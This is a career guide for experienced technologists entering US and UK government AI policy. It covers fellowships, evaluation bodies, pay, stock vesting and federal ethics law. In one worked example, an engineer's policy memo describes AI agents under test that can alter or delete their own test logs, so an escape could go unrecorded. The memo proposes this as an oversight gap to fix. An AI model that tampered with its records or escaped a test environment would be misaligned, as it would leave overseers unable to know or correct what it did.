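# Moving from the tech industry into government AI policy in mid-career

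## What the jobs are and what an experienced technologist brings

Governments hire people from the technology industry to help regulate, test and use AI. In the United States these jobs are in Congress, the White House and the federal agencies, and in the United Kingdom most are in the civil service. People who move in mid-career, after eight or more years as engineers, researchers or managers, bring technical knowledge that governments are short of, but they are new to how government works.

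### Policy, evaluation and delivery

Policy work means advising on, drafting or negotiating laws, rules and government positions on AI. Someone doing it might have two days to tell a senator what a bill on AI incidents would require of companies, who opposes it and which clause would fail in practice.

Evaluation work means testing AI models' capabilities, risks and safeguards for a government. A typical task is to find out whether a new model can help an amateur break into a company's network, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. NIST's official page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* because the federal government now says "super intelligence"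 for AI, a change described in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The center's tasks listed there include unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and voluntary agreements with developers. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release and has more than 100 technical staff.

Delivery work means building, buying or running the software and AI systems that agencies use. For example, a technologist might connect a commercial model to a benefits office's case files and control which staff can see which records. This work sometimes overlaps with evaluation. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI at the point of purchase.

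Many of the jobs that governments advertise to technologists are delivery jobs, including those in Tech Force, a US programme that places technologists in agencies. These jobs can be well worth doing, but an engineer who runs an agency's chatbot seldom has any say in what the law requires of the company that trained the model. The surest check is to ask what the person hired will produce. If it is a working system, the job is delivery work, even if the advertisement mentions shaping the future of AI.

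The common argument that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas is not a reason to take a software job in the hope of influencing regulation. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their careers to do good, makes this argument, but its *AI policy in the US government* uses "implementation" to mean policy work: getting the details of a rule right, drafting language that holds up and managing disputes between agencies.

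### Who does the work

Congress employs staff in the personal offices of its 535 members and on its committees. Personal staff cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and are more involved in writing bills. Nearly all of these posts are partisan. Technical expertise is less valuable in most congressional roles than in think tanks and federal agencies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter* (February 2026).

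In the executive branch, political appointees set direction. The administration chooses them and can remove them, and they usually leave when it does. Roughly 4,000 of some three million staff are political appointees, according to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*. Almost all the rest are civil servants, who keep their jobs when a new president takes office. They turn laws and orders into rules, such as the exact list of items that a company needs permission to export.

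Outside contractors do much of the research and analysis. The best known is RAND, a research organisation that works for several federal agencies. People often move between contractors and government, particularly when their party is out of power.

Britain has a simpler arrangement, in which civil servants do most of the work on AI and serve whichever party governs. UK AISI is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

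### 80,000 Hours' advice on where to start

80,000 Hours advises against taking a low-level US civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because promotion to a senior post usually takes many years. But it says the civil service could be a good route for people who already have a lot of relevant "career capital" (the skills, contacts and reputation a person carries from one job to the next).

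A technologist with 12 years' experience therefore has to ask at what level an agency would hire them. A post with responsibility for a subject or a team fits the advice, but a junior analyst's post does not, even at a famous agency, because they would spend years regaining the seniority they already had.

80,000 Hours thinks that work in industry or technical research is often more valuable than a generic policy background, because it shows that a person understands the technology. But it also says that senior roles often require or strongly prefer a policy master's, a law degree or a relevant PhD, and that these degrees can let people enter at a higher level. It generally thinks a PhD is not worth the time for someone going into policy, since it can take six years or more and the important decisions may be made before then. Experienced engineers without an advanced degree would do better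 to find out whether a particular post requires one before enrolling. The preference also varies with the administration. 80,000 Hours reports that 41% of mid-level and senior White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees, compared with 21% in President Trump's first term.

All of this is the judgement of careers advisers, who describe their research as medium-depth. They give no figures comparing how people fared on different routes.

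### What seniority is worth

Technical judgement carries over best to policy work. *Techies Wanted*, an essay from the period of the Biden administration's AI order and its aftermath, gives a second-hand account of an influential policymaker who did not know that adjusting a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. After learning this, the policymaker came to support restricting the open release of some models. The essay offers only anecdotes, but this one shows how much a policy position can depend on one fact that any machine-learning engineer knows. Interviews by the Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, similarly found that technical professionals in Congress brought data analysis, subject knowledge and the ability to absorb research quickly.

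Knowledge of how companies build AI and experience running technical teams are scarcer still, and evaluators in particular need the former. Geoffrey Irving had both when he joined UK AISI in April 2024, having led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls a meeting before he joined where he asked what he would work on, since others already had evaluations covered. Somebody asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and also advised on evaluations and diplomacy. The AI Security Institute now lists him as its former chief scientist.

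Jade Leung moved from leading OpenAI's governance team to UK AISI, where she became chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Irving's and Leung's appointments show that a government will give influential roles to senior people from AI companies. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat an engineer from a payments company, because Irving and Leung came from firms that the institute studies, and Leung's work at OpenAI was already about governance.

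Other parts of a technologist's experience do not carry over. A senior engineer knows how a design gets approved at work, but not how a committee amends a bill, or why a proposal may have to be attached to the annual defence bill to pass at all. Industry contacts help little in a meeting between agencies. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, Todd Moss, a former State Department official, describes a scientist walking into such a meeting of 25 people, 20 of them strangers, where everyone else has settled their position beforehand. On Moss's first day, his boss warned him that "the enemy is right here in the building", meaning that the hard part of foreign policy was getting the department's own offices to agree.

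Rank does not transfer reliably either. Moss was a deputy assistant secretary at 37, and a technologist of 45 may well report to someone younger who knows how the department works. Expertise can even get in the way. Moss thinks that people who arrive as the world's leading expert are unlikely to change policy, because they compare the result with an ideal solution when the task is to get the best outcome available in a messy situation.

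Most of all, newcomers give up control over outcomes. White House staff have to advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them, and a strong technical record does not protect anyone from being replaced. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI and then replaced him during onboarding, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his replacement resigned about three months later.

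### Reasons to stay put

Burnout is a danger. 80,000 Hours warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover, and congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. People can reduce the risk mainly by choosing the right post. Congress and the White House suit people who like a fast, social and political workplace, whereas agencies tend to reward technical knowledge and patience with bureaucracy.

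Partisan ties narrow the options, and for many roles a past donation can be enough to link someone to one party. Civil service posts are formally nonpartisan, which eases much of this concern, although some analysts argue that recent changes have brought political vetting into hiring for those posts too.

A newcomer could also make things worse by tying AI safety to one political camp, reassuring people about risks that nobody has under control, or holding back a technology that would have done a lot of good. A bad policy is also much harder to undo than a bad report. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions with a large possible downside, learn from those with experience, and take on projects that match their ability. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit that helps technologists into policy jobs, worries more about people who never start.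 His *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute* argues that a congressional staffer's job is to mobilise other people's expertise, so it is enough for staffers to know their own gaps and fill them quickly. Horizon's mission gives him a strong reason to encourage people, but his argument is still sound for a staffer who gathers advice, though weaker for an official who has to decide alone.

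The hardest objection to answer is that a person may have more influence in their current job, without taking a pay cut. Someone who decides how an AI company tests its models has a direct effect that few officials can match. Think tanks offer another route. Most of Moss's policy work outside government is writing private memos of one or two pages, each for a particular official. He says outsiders have more freedom to think big than staffers do, but he also calls the failure rate "huge".

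Irving weighed this choice and took the government job. He thought senior people were even scarcer in technical work close to policy than in safety research inside companies, and he worried that safety work at a company also speeds up AI development. Of the many people he asked, all but one thought the government job was the better choice. His account appears on his employer's website and ends with an invitation to apply, so it may favor the government job. It also compares government with a safety team at a leading AI company, and an engineer whose current job has nothing to do with AI safety gives up far less influence by leaving.

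### Cheap ways to test the fit

A technologist can answer all of these questions without quitting their job. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informational conversations are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area of Washington or find out which role might suit them. It recommends the networking guide on Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free site run by Horizon that also has profiles of institutions and guides to policy areas. It also suggests BlueDot Impact's course on AI governance, which takes six days full time or can fit around a job.

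Conversations are useful for learning what a job involves, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone will offer it to you. One software developer in Canada, after about five years of full-time coding, took a policy master's degree, did a government internship and sent a senior official regular summaries of AI safety research. People in the field said the developer sounded well qualified. The developer then applied for every government post that looked related to technology policy and got no interviews, and later blamed a shortage of jobs and a lack of hard policy experience. This is a single case from a smaller job market than Washington's, but it suggests using those 20 to 30 conversations to ask more bluntly whether the person would interview you for the post and, if not, what is missing.

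The other useful test is to do some of the work. A former security engineer who interned at TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, found that daily work in technology policy centers on reading and writing. Most engineers who do both one evening a week for two months will learn whether they could stand it full time. People drawn to evaluation work can try responding to a public consultation. For example, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task.

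### From a technical problem to a one-page memo

Writing a memo for a congressional office tests several of these skills at once. Suppose an infrastructure engineer with 12 years' experience notices a weakness in how companies test AI agents. The agents run in a sealed environment, but their service account inherits permission to write to the storage that holds the logs, and the logs expire after seven days. If an agent got out, nobody could be sure what it had done. The engineer's first draft is four pages long and includes a network diagram, a comparison of three storage products and a proposal for cryptographically signed logs.

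The person who will read it probably also handles education and agriculture. Congressional staffers cover broad portfolios and are rarely expert in any one area, as MIT Communication Lab's *Congressional Hill meeting* explains. The second draft looks like this:

> **To:** Legislative assistant for science and technology
>
> **From:** [Name], infrastructure engineer, 12 years' experience, [employer, town, telephone, email]
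>
> **Request:** Please ask the Congresswoman to write to the director of NIST and ask how many of the AI developers that have agreements with NIST's AI testing centre (CAISI) keep test records that the AI system cannot alter.
>
> **Problem:** Companies test new AI systems in sealed-off networks. If a system gets out, investigators need a reliable record of what it did. In my experience, the system under test can sometimes change or delete that record.
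>
> **Why this office:** The Congresswoman sits on the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. Two data centres in the district rent computers to AI developers.
>
> **Likely objection:** Companies may say this exposes trade secrets, but NIST would only have to provide a number.

The revised version omits the diagram, the products, the signed logs, every term that needs a glossary, and anything the engineer learned under a confidentiality agreement. A comparison with a flight recorder replaces the page on the service account and its permissions.

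The engineer's additions are mostly non-technical. The request comes first and names who should do what. The American Geophysical Union's *Tips for Creating a One-Pager* recommends a specific request, no more than three main points, contact details and facts about the district. *Effectively communicating with DC policymakers* adds that a memo should keep to one proposal and address the arguments against it, so the objection has its own paragraph.

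The request is also much smaller than the one the engineer wanted to make. A letter needs only one member's signature, while a law requiring tamper-proof logs would need a bill, a committee and allies in both parties. If NIST replies that it does not know the number, the office could raise the issue at the next hearing. Before sending the memo, the engineer should read NIST's published key practices on incident readiness, in case they already answer the question, and ask someone who has worked in government to mark up the draft.

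## Choosing a way in

The TechCongress application includes a policy memo like the engineer's. Its senior fellowship gives policy work to people with eight or more years' experience, so it is the closest match for an experienced technologist who wants to influence AI law, but applications don't reopen until summer 2027. The federal programmes that recruited technologists during 2026 lead mostly to delivery work, while CAISI and UK AISI hire their evaluators directly.

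### TechCongress's senior fellowship

A senior fellow spends a year working for a member of Congress or a congressional committee, and reports to someone senior such as a chief of staff. The duties listed in TechCongress' *the Senior Congressional innovation Fellowship* include researching policy, writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions. Fellows do not build products. They spend much of an ordinary day reading bills, following the news, meeting interested groups and advising other staff, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and they rarely get a law passed.

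Mid-career applicants need at least eight years of work or postgraduate study, so an engineer with six years in industry and a two-year master's meets this requirement. Internships do not count. Someone with seven years can apply for both the senior and the early-career fellowship and let the selection team decide. Applicants need to understand how technology works and be able to explain it, but they do not need a computer science degree or government experience.

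The citizenship rule is stricter. Applicants must be US citizens, or have or be eligible for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that protects from deportation some people brought to the country as children. Fellows also have to live in Washington, because they accompany members to hearings and votes. They do not need a security clearance, though some committees that require one may be reluctant to host fellows without it.

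The TechCongress application consists of an essay on qualifications, an essay on motivation, a technology policy memo, a résumé of no more than two pages and the names of two referees, who do not have to write letters of recommendation. Applicants remove their name, photograph and LinkedIn address from the résumé because the first round of review is anonymous. Reputation therefore counts for little at this stage, and the memo and essays matter more. TechCongress does not forbid using AI to write them, but it points out that every applicant has the same models. A memo about a problem the applicant had to fix at work is harder to imitate.

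People who pass the first review have a 20-minute interview and then a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks references before making offers. Selection takes about eight to ten weeks. Unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, so anyone who wants criticism of their memo would do better to ask a current or former congressional staffer for it before applying.

The fellowship starts with three weeks of orientation. Fellows learn about legislative procedure, committee powers, memo writing and oversight letters, and they visit universities, civil society groups and companies. They then have three weeks to find an office. TechCongress arranges meetings and uses its contacts, but fellows do most of the searching themselves, much like another round of job interviews. Someone who wants to work on AI should ask each office which committees the member sits on and what AI legislation it expects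 to handle that year, since these may matter more than how well known the member is.

All 95 fellows so far have found a congressional office. Afterwards, about a third stay in government, a third go to civil society organisations or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. These are TechCongress's own figures, and they combine the senior and early-career fellowships, so they do not show how mid-career people fared. They also do not show what the fellows would have done otherwise, and people who give up a year in industry to work in Congress were probably already interested in a policy career. Still, a successful applicant can be fairly confident of getting an office. The later careers suggest that the fellowships are a good way into technology policy generally, but not a dependable way into a permanent government job.

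The class that starts in January 2027 is full. Applications for January 2028 open in summer 2027, which leaves time to have the conversations and write the practice memos first. TechCongress describes the senior programme as lasting 13 months, because fellows can extend their year by a month while they look for their next job.

### The Horizon Fellowship

The main alternative to TechCongress is the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, which places people with expertise in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington for up to two years. It offers a wider choice of hosts, which can help because someone who wants to work on export controls, for example, may learn more in an agency than in Congress.

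The Horizon fellowship can suit mid-career applicants, including those with no policy background, but it is also for people at the start of their careers, so a technologist with 12 years' experience should ask Horizon what work its hosts have given people at a similar stage. Placements in federal agencies generally require US citizenship, so anyone without it should ask about think tank placements before applying.

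Horizon's application rounds have usually closed around the end of summer for a start the following year, so December is normally too late to apply for the next class. Spring is a sensible time to check the dates and citizenship rules for the class after that.

### What became of two well-known routes

Older advice often sends experienced engineers to the US Digital Service, a White House team that the Obama administration created after the failed launch of healthcare.gov. A former recruiter says in FedScoop's *Trump’s Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders* (2025) that the team wanted people with more than ten years' experience. In January 2025, President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service and placed his cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), inside it. Dozens of the original team's employees resigned or lost their jobs that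 year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026).

The cost-cutting organisation ended on 4 July 2026, but the US DOGE Service still exists. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out in August that the president's order never called for the wider service to close. The service grew from about 70 staff in January 2026 to about 90 by April. Chase Ausley, one of its directors, said in FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026) that it is growing and typically hires mid-career people with management experience. That makes it one of the few federal technology teams that actively seek people at this stage.

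Its staff do delivery work, helping agencies plan and build technology such as systems for sharing patients' health records. They usually serve for two years. People disagree about whether the service is still the one that older guides recommend. A former engineer told Nextgov/FCW that "this is a different organization", even if it still works on some of the old projects. Ausley said it now concentrates on technology strategy, not on cutting jobs and contracts. An applicant could ask to speak to someone on the team they would join, and find out which agency they would work for and who decides what gets built.

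Applicants must be US citizens or US nationals, a status that covers people from American Samoa. They have to work in person five days a week in the Washington area, and USDS's *Hiring FAQ* rules out any help with relocation. Applicants send a two-page résumé, which the service advises them to use to describe their achievements and the results, not just list the technologies they know. Engineers and product managers then do a take-home assessment and up to three interviews. USDS's *Apply now* says rejected applicants have to wait a year before reapplying. USDS said on its website in early 2026 that it was always hiring, and Ausley's comments in April are the latest clear sign of growth. Mathias Rechtzigel, who worked on the original team, says many of its alumni went back to the private sector with a better knowledge of government.

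The AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a worse bet. The department planned a team of 50, modeled on the US Digital Service, and had made its first ten hires by June 2024, according to Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024). More than 14,000 people applied, many of them from large technology companies. By March 2026, reports suggested that the team had disbanded and its remaining members had moved to other work. DHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about the team for *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group* (2026), so the closure is not officially confirmed. The AI Corps is worth planning a move around only if DHS advertises for it again.

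Its former leader, Chris Kraft, is now chief information officer of the Secret Service, which is part of DHS. In March 2026 he was recruiting ten people for a similar group there, to work on tasks such as identifying counterfeit currency. The skills are much the same, but this is delivery work for a law enforcement agency, and the ten places will fill quickly.

Older guides mention two other options that no longer exist. The Trump administration disbanded 18F, a team of engineers and consultants that built open-source tools for agencies. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which was for people starting their careers anyway, ended in 2025.

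### Tech Force and the Presidential Innovation Fellows

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people a year, most of them early in their careers, for terms of one to two years. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, generally uses "early career" to mean less than five to seven years of work. Former members of the US Digital Service objected that government technology needs more experienced people, but Kupor rejected this argument.

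Tech Force has a smaller track for experienced people, who join as engineering managers to lead and mentor its junior teams. It appears to draw these managers mostly, or perhaps only, from partner companies, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI. About 30 companies had joined by early 2026, including Apple, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. OPM later added nine more, including Cisco, Scale AI and Wiz. These companies can nominate employees, who take unpaid leave or resign to work for the government.

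A manager at one of these companies should therefore start by asking their employer whether it nominates people, how it chooses them, and whether it will promise in writing to take them back. Partners may commit to considering Tech Force alumni for jobs, but that does not oblige them to hold a manager's post open. Tech Force offers much less to a senior engineer at a company outside the scheme, who could apply for a technical vacancy but would be competing for a job designed for someone with less experience.

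Tech Force work is mainly delivery, with projects that include AI implementation, application development, data modernisation and digital services. Evaluation is not listed, although LawAI argues that it would fit and would help to attract good people. OPM runs the recruitment and the technical assessment, but each agency decides whom to hire, pays them and chooses their projects. An applicant who does well in the assessment may therefore still have to persuade an agency to hire them.

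LawAI also recommends letting people who complete the programme move into permanent federal posts without competing against the general public. That would make the programme a better way into a government career, but the change was only a proposal when LawAI wrote, so applicants can count on it only if their offer includes it.

Applications for the first round of Tech Force closed on 2 February 2026. In June, the Pentagon started its own recruitment effort under the program (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*). Anyone applying in December 2026 should check the Tech Force site for current vacancies, since agencies may be recruiting at different times.

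The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme is smaller and better suited to senior people. In April 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a class of 17 technology experts from companies, startups and other organisations, each spending a year at one of ten agencies. Much of the work is building technology, such as AI tools to speed up infrastructure permits. But one project helps carry out a law on reporting cyber incidents, which is closer to policy work, and NIST is one of the host agencies. Leave from an employer is also easier to arrange for one year than for two. The 2026 class has already started, so newcomers can watch for the next intake and ask which agencies will take part.

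### Working for CAISI or UK AISI

People who want to test AI models should usually apply directly to the testing bodies. CAISI is part of NIST, so its permanent and term posts are federal jobs, which normally go to US citizens. It recruits when it has vacancies, not in an annual class. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, some nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend their employees to a federal agency. Private companies cannot, so an engineer at a technology company would have to join as an employee or through a fellowship.

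A strong application shows that the person can design a fair test as well as build AI systems. For example, a security engineer could describe how they measured whether an AI agent broke into a practice network, how they ruled out lucky guesses, and what the result did not prove. Experience running a cloud platform or managing a large team is also useful, but better as a supplement to this kind of evidence.

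UK AISI also hires directly, mostly for work in London. It has often advertised technical posts as fixed-term appointments, so applicants should check the end date and ask how many people stay on. The wider civil service is open to British and Irish citizens, to Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, and to many EU citizens with settled or pre-settled status. American citizenship alone does not normally qualify. But the institute has said in past advertisements that it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality, and has encouraged people to apply even if they do not meet the standard requirements. An American with relevant experience should therefore ask about eligibility and a visa before ruling it out.

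Past residence can be a bigger obstacle than nationality. UK AISI has said it strongly prefers people who can get a counter-terrorist check, which normally requires about three years' residence in the UK. The next level of vetting, security check clearance, normally requires about five. These limits are not always absolute, but a British citizen who has spent the past decade in California may have more trouble meeting them than an Indian citizen who has worked in London for six years. The recruiter can confirm the requirements for a particular post, since some jobs need more access to secret information than others.

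### State government

A state job may suit someone who wants to work on regulation but cannot move to Washington. California is the obvious place to look, because many of the leading AI companies are there and the state has its own law on advanced models. Since 2026, that law has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The state needs people who can decide what counts as a serious incident and what to do with the reports, and someone who has run an incident response team at a technology company already knows a good deal about both.

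California has a mid-career AI policy fellowship, which lets people try this work without committing to a permanent state job. Before applying, it helps to know whether it is recruiting for 2027, which office would host the fellow and how much time the fellow would have to spend in Sacramento. The host matters most, because a fellow in the legislature may help write the next AI law, while one in an agency is more likely to work on carrying out the current one or on how the state uses AI itself. State jobs usually require permission to work in the US but not citizenship, so they are a good place to start for permanent residents with no federal option, although a fellowship can set its own rules.

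### Matching the routes to your circumstances

Citizenship and location rule out more options than experience does, so checking them first saves time. If you need to go back to your current employer, it is best to agree on a right to return before accepting an offer, even on the Tech Force track for partner companies.

| Route | Citizenship | Main work | Returning to an employer | Relocation | Status in December 2026 |
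|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress senior fellowship | US citizens and people eligible for DACA | Policy | One year; agree leave yourself | Washington | Closed; opens summer 2027 for January 2028 |
| Horizon Fellowship | US citizens for most agency placements; ask about others | Policy | Up to two years; agree leave yourself | Washington | Usually between rounds; check dates in spring |
| US DOGE Service | US citizens and nationals | Delivery | Usually two years; agree leave yourself | Washington area, five days a week | Still operating; growing in April 2026 |
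| Tech Force, managers' track | Normally US citizens | Delivery | Unpaid leave from a partner company, or resignation; get any promise to take you back in writing | Depends on the agency | First round closed in February; ask your employer about nominations |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Normally US citizens | Mostly delivery | One year; agree leave yourself | Depends on the agency | 2026 class in post; watch for the next intake |
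| CAISI | Normally US citizens | Evaluation | Loans from universities and some nonprofits only | Check the vacancy | Hires when it has vacancies |
| UK AISI | Civil service rules, with possible exceptions; past UK residence matters | Evaluation | Often fixed-term; ask about secondment | Mostly London | Hires when it has vacancies |
| California AI policy fellowship | Check the fellowship's rules | Policy | Agree leave yourself | Sacramento; ask about remote days | Check whether a 2027 round is open |

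## Working out pay, stock and conflicts of interest

Senior engineers at large technology companies will usually take a pay cut on any of these routes, and they may lose more in stock than in salary. Owning shares can also limit what they can work on, because US ethics law keeps executive branch officials out of decisions that affect their own investments.

### What the jobs pay

TechCongress paid its 2026 senior fellows $96,750. It advertised $100,600 for the 2027 class (TechCongress, 2026), and the figure may change again for the January 2028 class. Fellows can also claim up to $425 a month towards health insurance, $500 for work clothes, and up to $2,000 each for moving, the first month's accommodation, travel and professional development. These allowances cover much of the cost of moving to Washington but replace little of a technology salary.

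Most federal agencies pay on the General Schedule, a scale that runs from GS-1 to GS-15 with ten steps in each grade. In the Washington area in 2026, OPM lists GS-14 salaries from $143,913 to $187,093. GS-15 starts at $169,279, and nobody on the scale can earn more than $197,200. Agencies can start a well-qualified newcomer above the first step, but they have to agree to it before the person's first day. The top step of GS-14 pays over $43,000 more than the bottom, so it is worth asking for a higher step.

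Tech Force advertises salaries of $150,000 to $200,000, and most of its posts are GS-13 or GS-14 (Smith, *You can make up to $200K working in Trump's new 'Tech Force'*, 2025). GS-13 pay stops at $158,322 in Washington, so an applicant who expects $180,000 should check the grade. A few senior technical and scientific posts are outside the General Schedule and can pay up to $228,000 (Kupor, *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*, 2025). Federal salaries may not rise in 2027. President Trump plans a pay freeze, though dozens of unions have asked Congress to override it with a raise of at least 3.8% (Federal News Network, *Unions urge Congress to reject Trump's federal pay freeze*, 2026).

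The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays most of its technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. Its *Expression of Interest*, an open call for researchers and engineers, lists each salary as a base plus a technical allowance. AISI pays 28.97% of the base into the employee's pension, but nothing on the allowance. For example, someone on £105,000 has a base of £61,620 and an allowance of £43,380. AISI contributes about £17,850 to their pension, but would contribute about £30,400 if the rate applied to the full salary. The top two levels have the same base, so a promotion from £135,000 to £145,000 doesn't increase the pension contribution. People on secondment from another employer may get different benefits.

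### How much the stock matters

Suppose an engineer earns $220,000 a year in salary and $180,000 a year in restricted stock units (RSUs). RSUs are shares that an employer promises and then hands over in stages, a process called vesting. People who resign typically lose any RSUs that have not vested. The table compares three moves before tax, assuming a steady share price and ignoring bonuses and benefits.

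| Move | Government pay or stipend | Vesting stock | Fall from $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resign for a TechCongress fellowship at the 2027 rate | $100,600 | $0 | $299,400 |
| Resign for an agency job | $175,000 | $0 | $225,000 |
| Take leave for the same agency job while stock vests | $175,000 | $180,000 | $45,000 |

With the 2026 stipend, the first loss would have been $303,250. The agency job pays $74,400 more than the fellowship, but keeping the stock is worth $180,000 a year, so an engineer with an agency offer should find out whether leave is possible before negotiating salary.

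The third option becomes less valuable over time because many companies give employees a new stock award every year, and someone on leave may not get one. If the $180,000 comes from four overlapping awards that each vest over four years, missing one award would cut the second year's stock to $135,000.

### Two criminal laws

Two federal laws determine whether an executive branch official can keep company stock and what they can do while they own it. One of them, Section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, a current employer or a company that has agreed to hire them later. An engineer on unpaid leave from Microsoft would have to stay out of decisions about Microsoft's contracts (known as recusal) even if they owned no Microsoft shares.

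Section 209 forbids officials to accept outside pay for their government work. If a company tops up a former employee's federal salary as a reward for public service, both can face a fine or prison, even if the official's work never involves the company.

Before March 2026, it was unclear whether stock that vested during government service counted as this kind of outside pay. OPM saw this uncertainty as a serious obstacle to recruiting managers for Tech Force.

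### The March 2026 opinion

OPM asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, whether Tech Force members could keep RSUs they had earned but not yet received. The office's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (3 March 2026) concluded that they generally could.

The opinion uses an invented example. In December 2024, Company A gives an employee RSUs that vest every quarter for three years, provided the employee stays with the company. In January 2026, the employee takes unpaid leave for a 12-month job at an agency that buys from Company A. Vesting breaks section 209 only if there is an "intentional, direct link" between the stock and the government work. The office considered six factors:

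1. **Dealings between the company and the agency.** An ordinary contract is acceptable. It could be a problem if the contract used up much of a small agency's money or brought in a large part of the company's revenue.
2. **The employee's power to help the company.** Recusal removes most of this concern.
3. **The company's stated intention.** Company A would confirm that it was not paying for government service. The office gives this little weight, since a company is unlikely to admit the opposite.
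4. **Evidence of another motive.** Companies use RSUs to reward past work and persuade people to stay.
5. **Payments to people outside government.** It helps if employees on medical or parental leave keep vesting, but it helps much more if the company also grants leave for other jobs.
6. **The basis for the payment.** The stock should vest on the same terms for everyone on comparable leave.

The main reason for the conclusion is that Company A set the amount and the vesting dates long before the employee's government job came up. The company can choose whether to grant leave, but if it does, the stock vests automatically. The office compared this with its 1976 advice on White House Fellows, who spend a year working in government. Under that advice, a company could count the year towards an employee's seniority, and so towards longer holidays in future, but could not pay for holiday "earned"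 during the fellowship. The office admitted that vesting stock was a closer question than seniority.

The same reasoning makes new stock awards risky. The office would not say whether a company could legally make a discretionary award shortly after nominating someone, and it had similar doubts about an award made shortly before. It advised OPM to tell partner companies to finish making such awards before they consider nominations. In one version of the example, Company A also provides health insurance to people on "civic leave" for up to 13 months, which could be a problem if people who took leave for other jobs did not get the same cover. An employee should therefore ask for the written leave policy and find out whether anyone has used it to take a job outside government.

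### Who the opinion leaves out

The conclusion depends on several assumptions. Company A is a large, publicly traded company with many customers, and it gives employees standard stock awards. The employee recuses themselves from anything affecting the company and works at GS-14 level on specific technology projects, with no policymaking role. OPM also told the office that the typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced, so the opinion does not cover senior executives' more complicated packages.

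The opinion does not deal with start-up equity either. A researcher might resign from a private AI company, where stock awards may be unusual, to write rules on model testing at the Commerce Department. If the researcher's unvested equity lapses on resignation, there is no continuing payment for section 209 to forbid. But some companies let stock vest after people leave, and the opinion does not settle whether this researcher could accept it. Section 209 has an exception for some benefit plans that a former employer runs, including stock bonus plans, but the office left open whether RSUs qualify.

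Shares the researcher already owns raise a section 208 problem, which the office did not examine because OPM had asked it to assume recusal. Someone in this position needs a written answer from the hiring agency's ethics office, based on their stock agreement and job description.

### The dispute over divided loyalties

In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, ethics lawyers criticised the arrangement. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, thinks the real danger lies in section 208. He objected to officials advising on AI while holding AI stock, and said "in the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go". Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government, having pushed out technologists, was replacing them with people who might still be loyal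 to a company.

OPM argues that the stock is payment for work already done. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that nearly anyone the government wanted to recruit from industry for such programmes would have deferred pay, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. An OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion gave "much-needed clarity" and would help the government recruit.

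Kupor's argument is a good answer to the claim that the stock is a second salary, but not to Painter's objection, because an official has the same reason to protect a company's share price whether they earned the shares last year or this year. Only recusal or selling the shares addresses that conflict, and recusal is harder when the official's job is to bring AI into government and the company sells AI.

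By late May there was still little experience to judge by. The spokesperson had mentioned more than 100 managers, but the first was only about to start and about 15 others were waiting to be matched with an agency, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026). In August, CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* called for an inquiry into Kupor's own financial interest in a Tech Force partner. This is an allegation, and it does not concern vesting stock.

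### When recusal leaves too little to do

Recusal is easiest in delivery work. An engineer on leave from a cloud company can build a claims system for the Department of Veterans Affairs and let a colleague handle any contract the company might win. The engineer would have to stay out of the whole competition for that contract, because a rival's win would affect their employer too.

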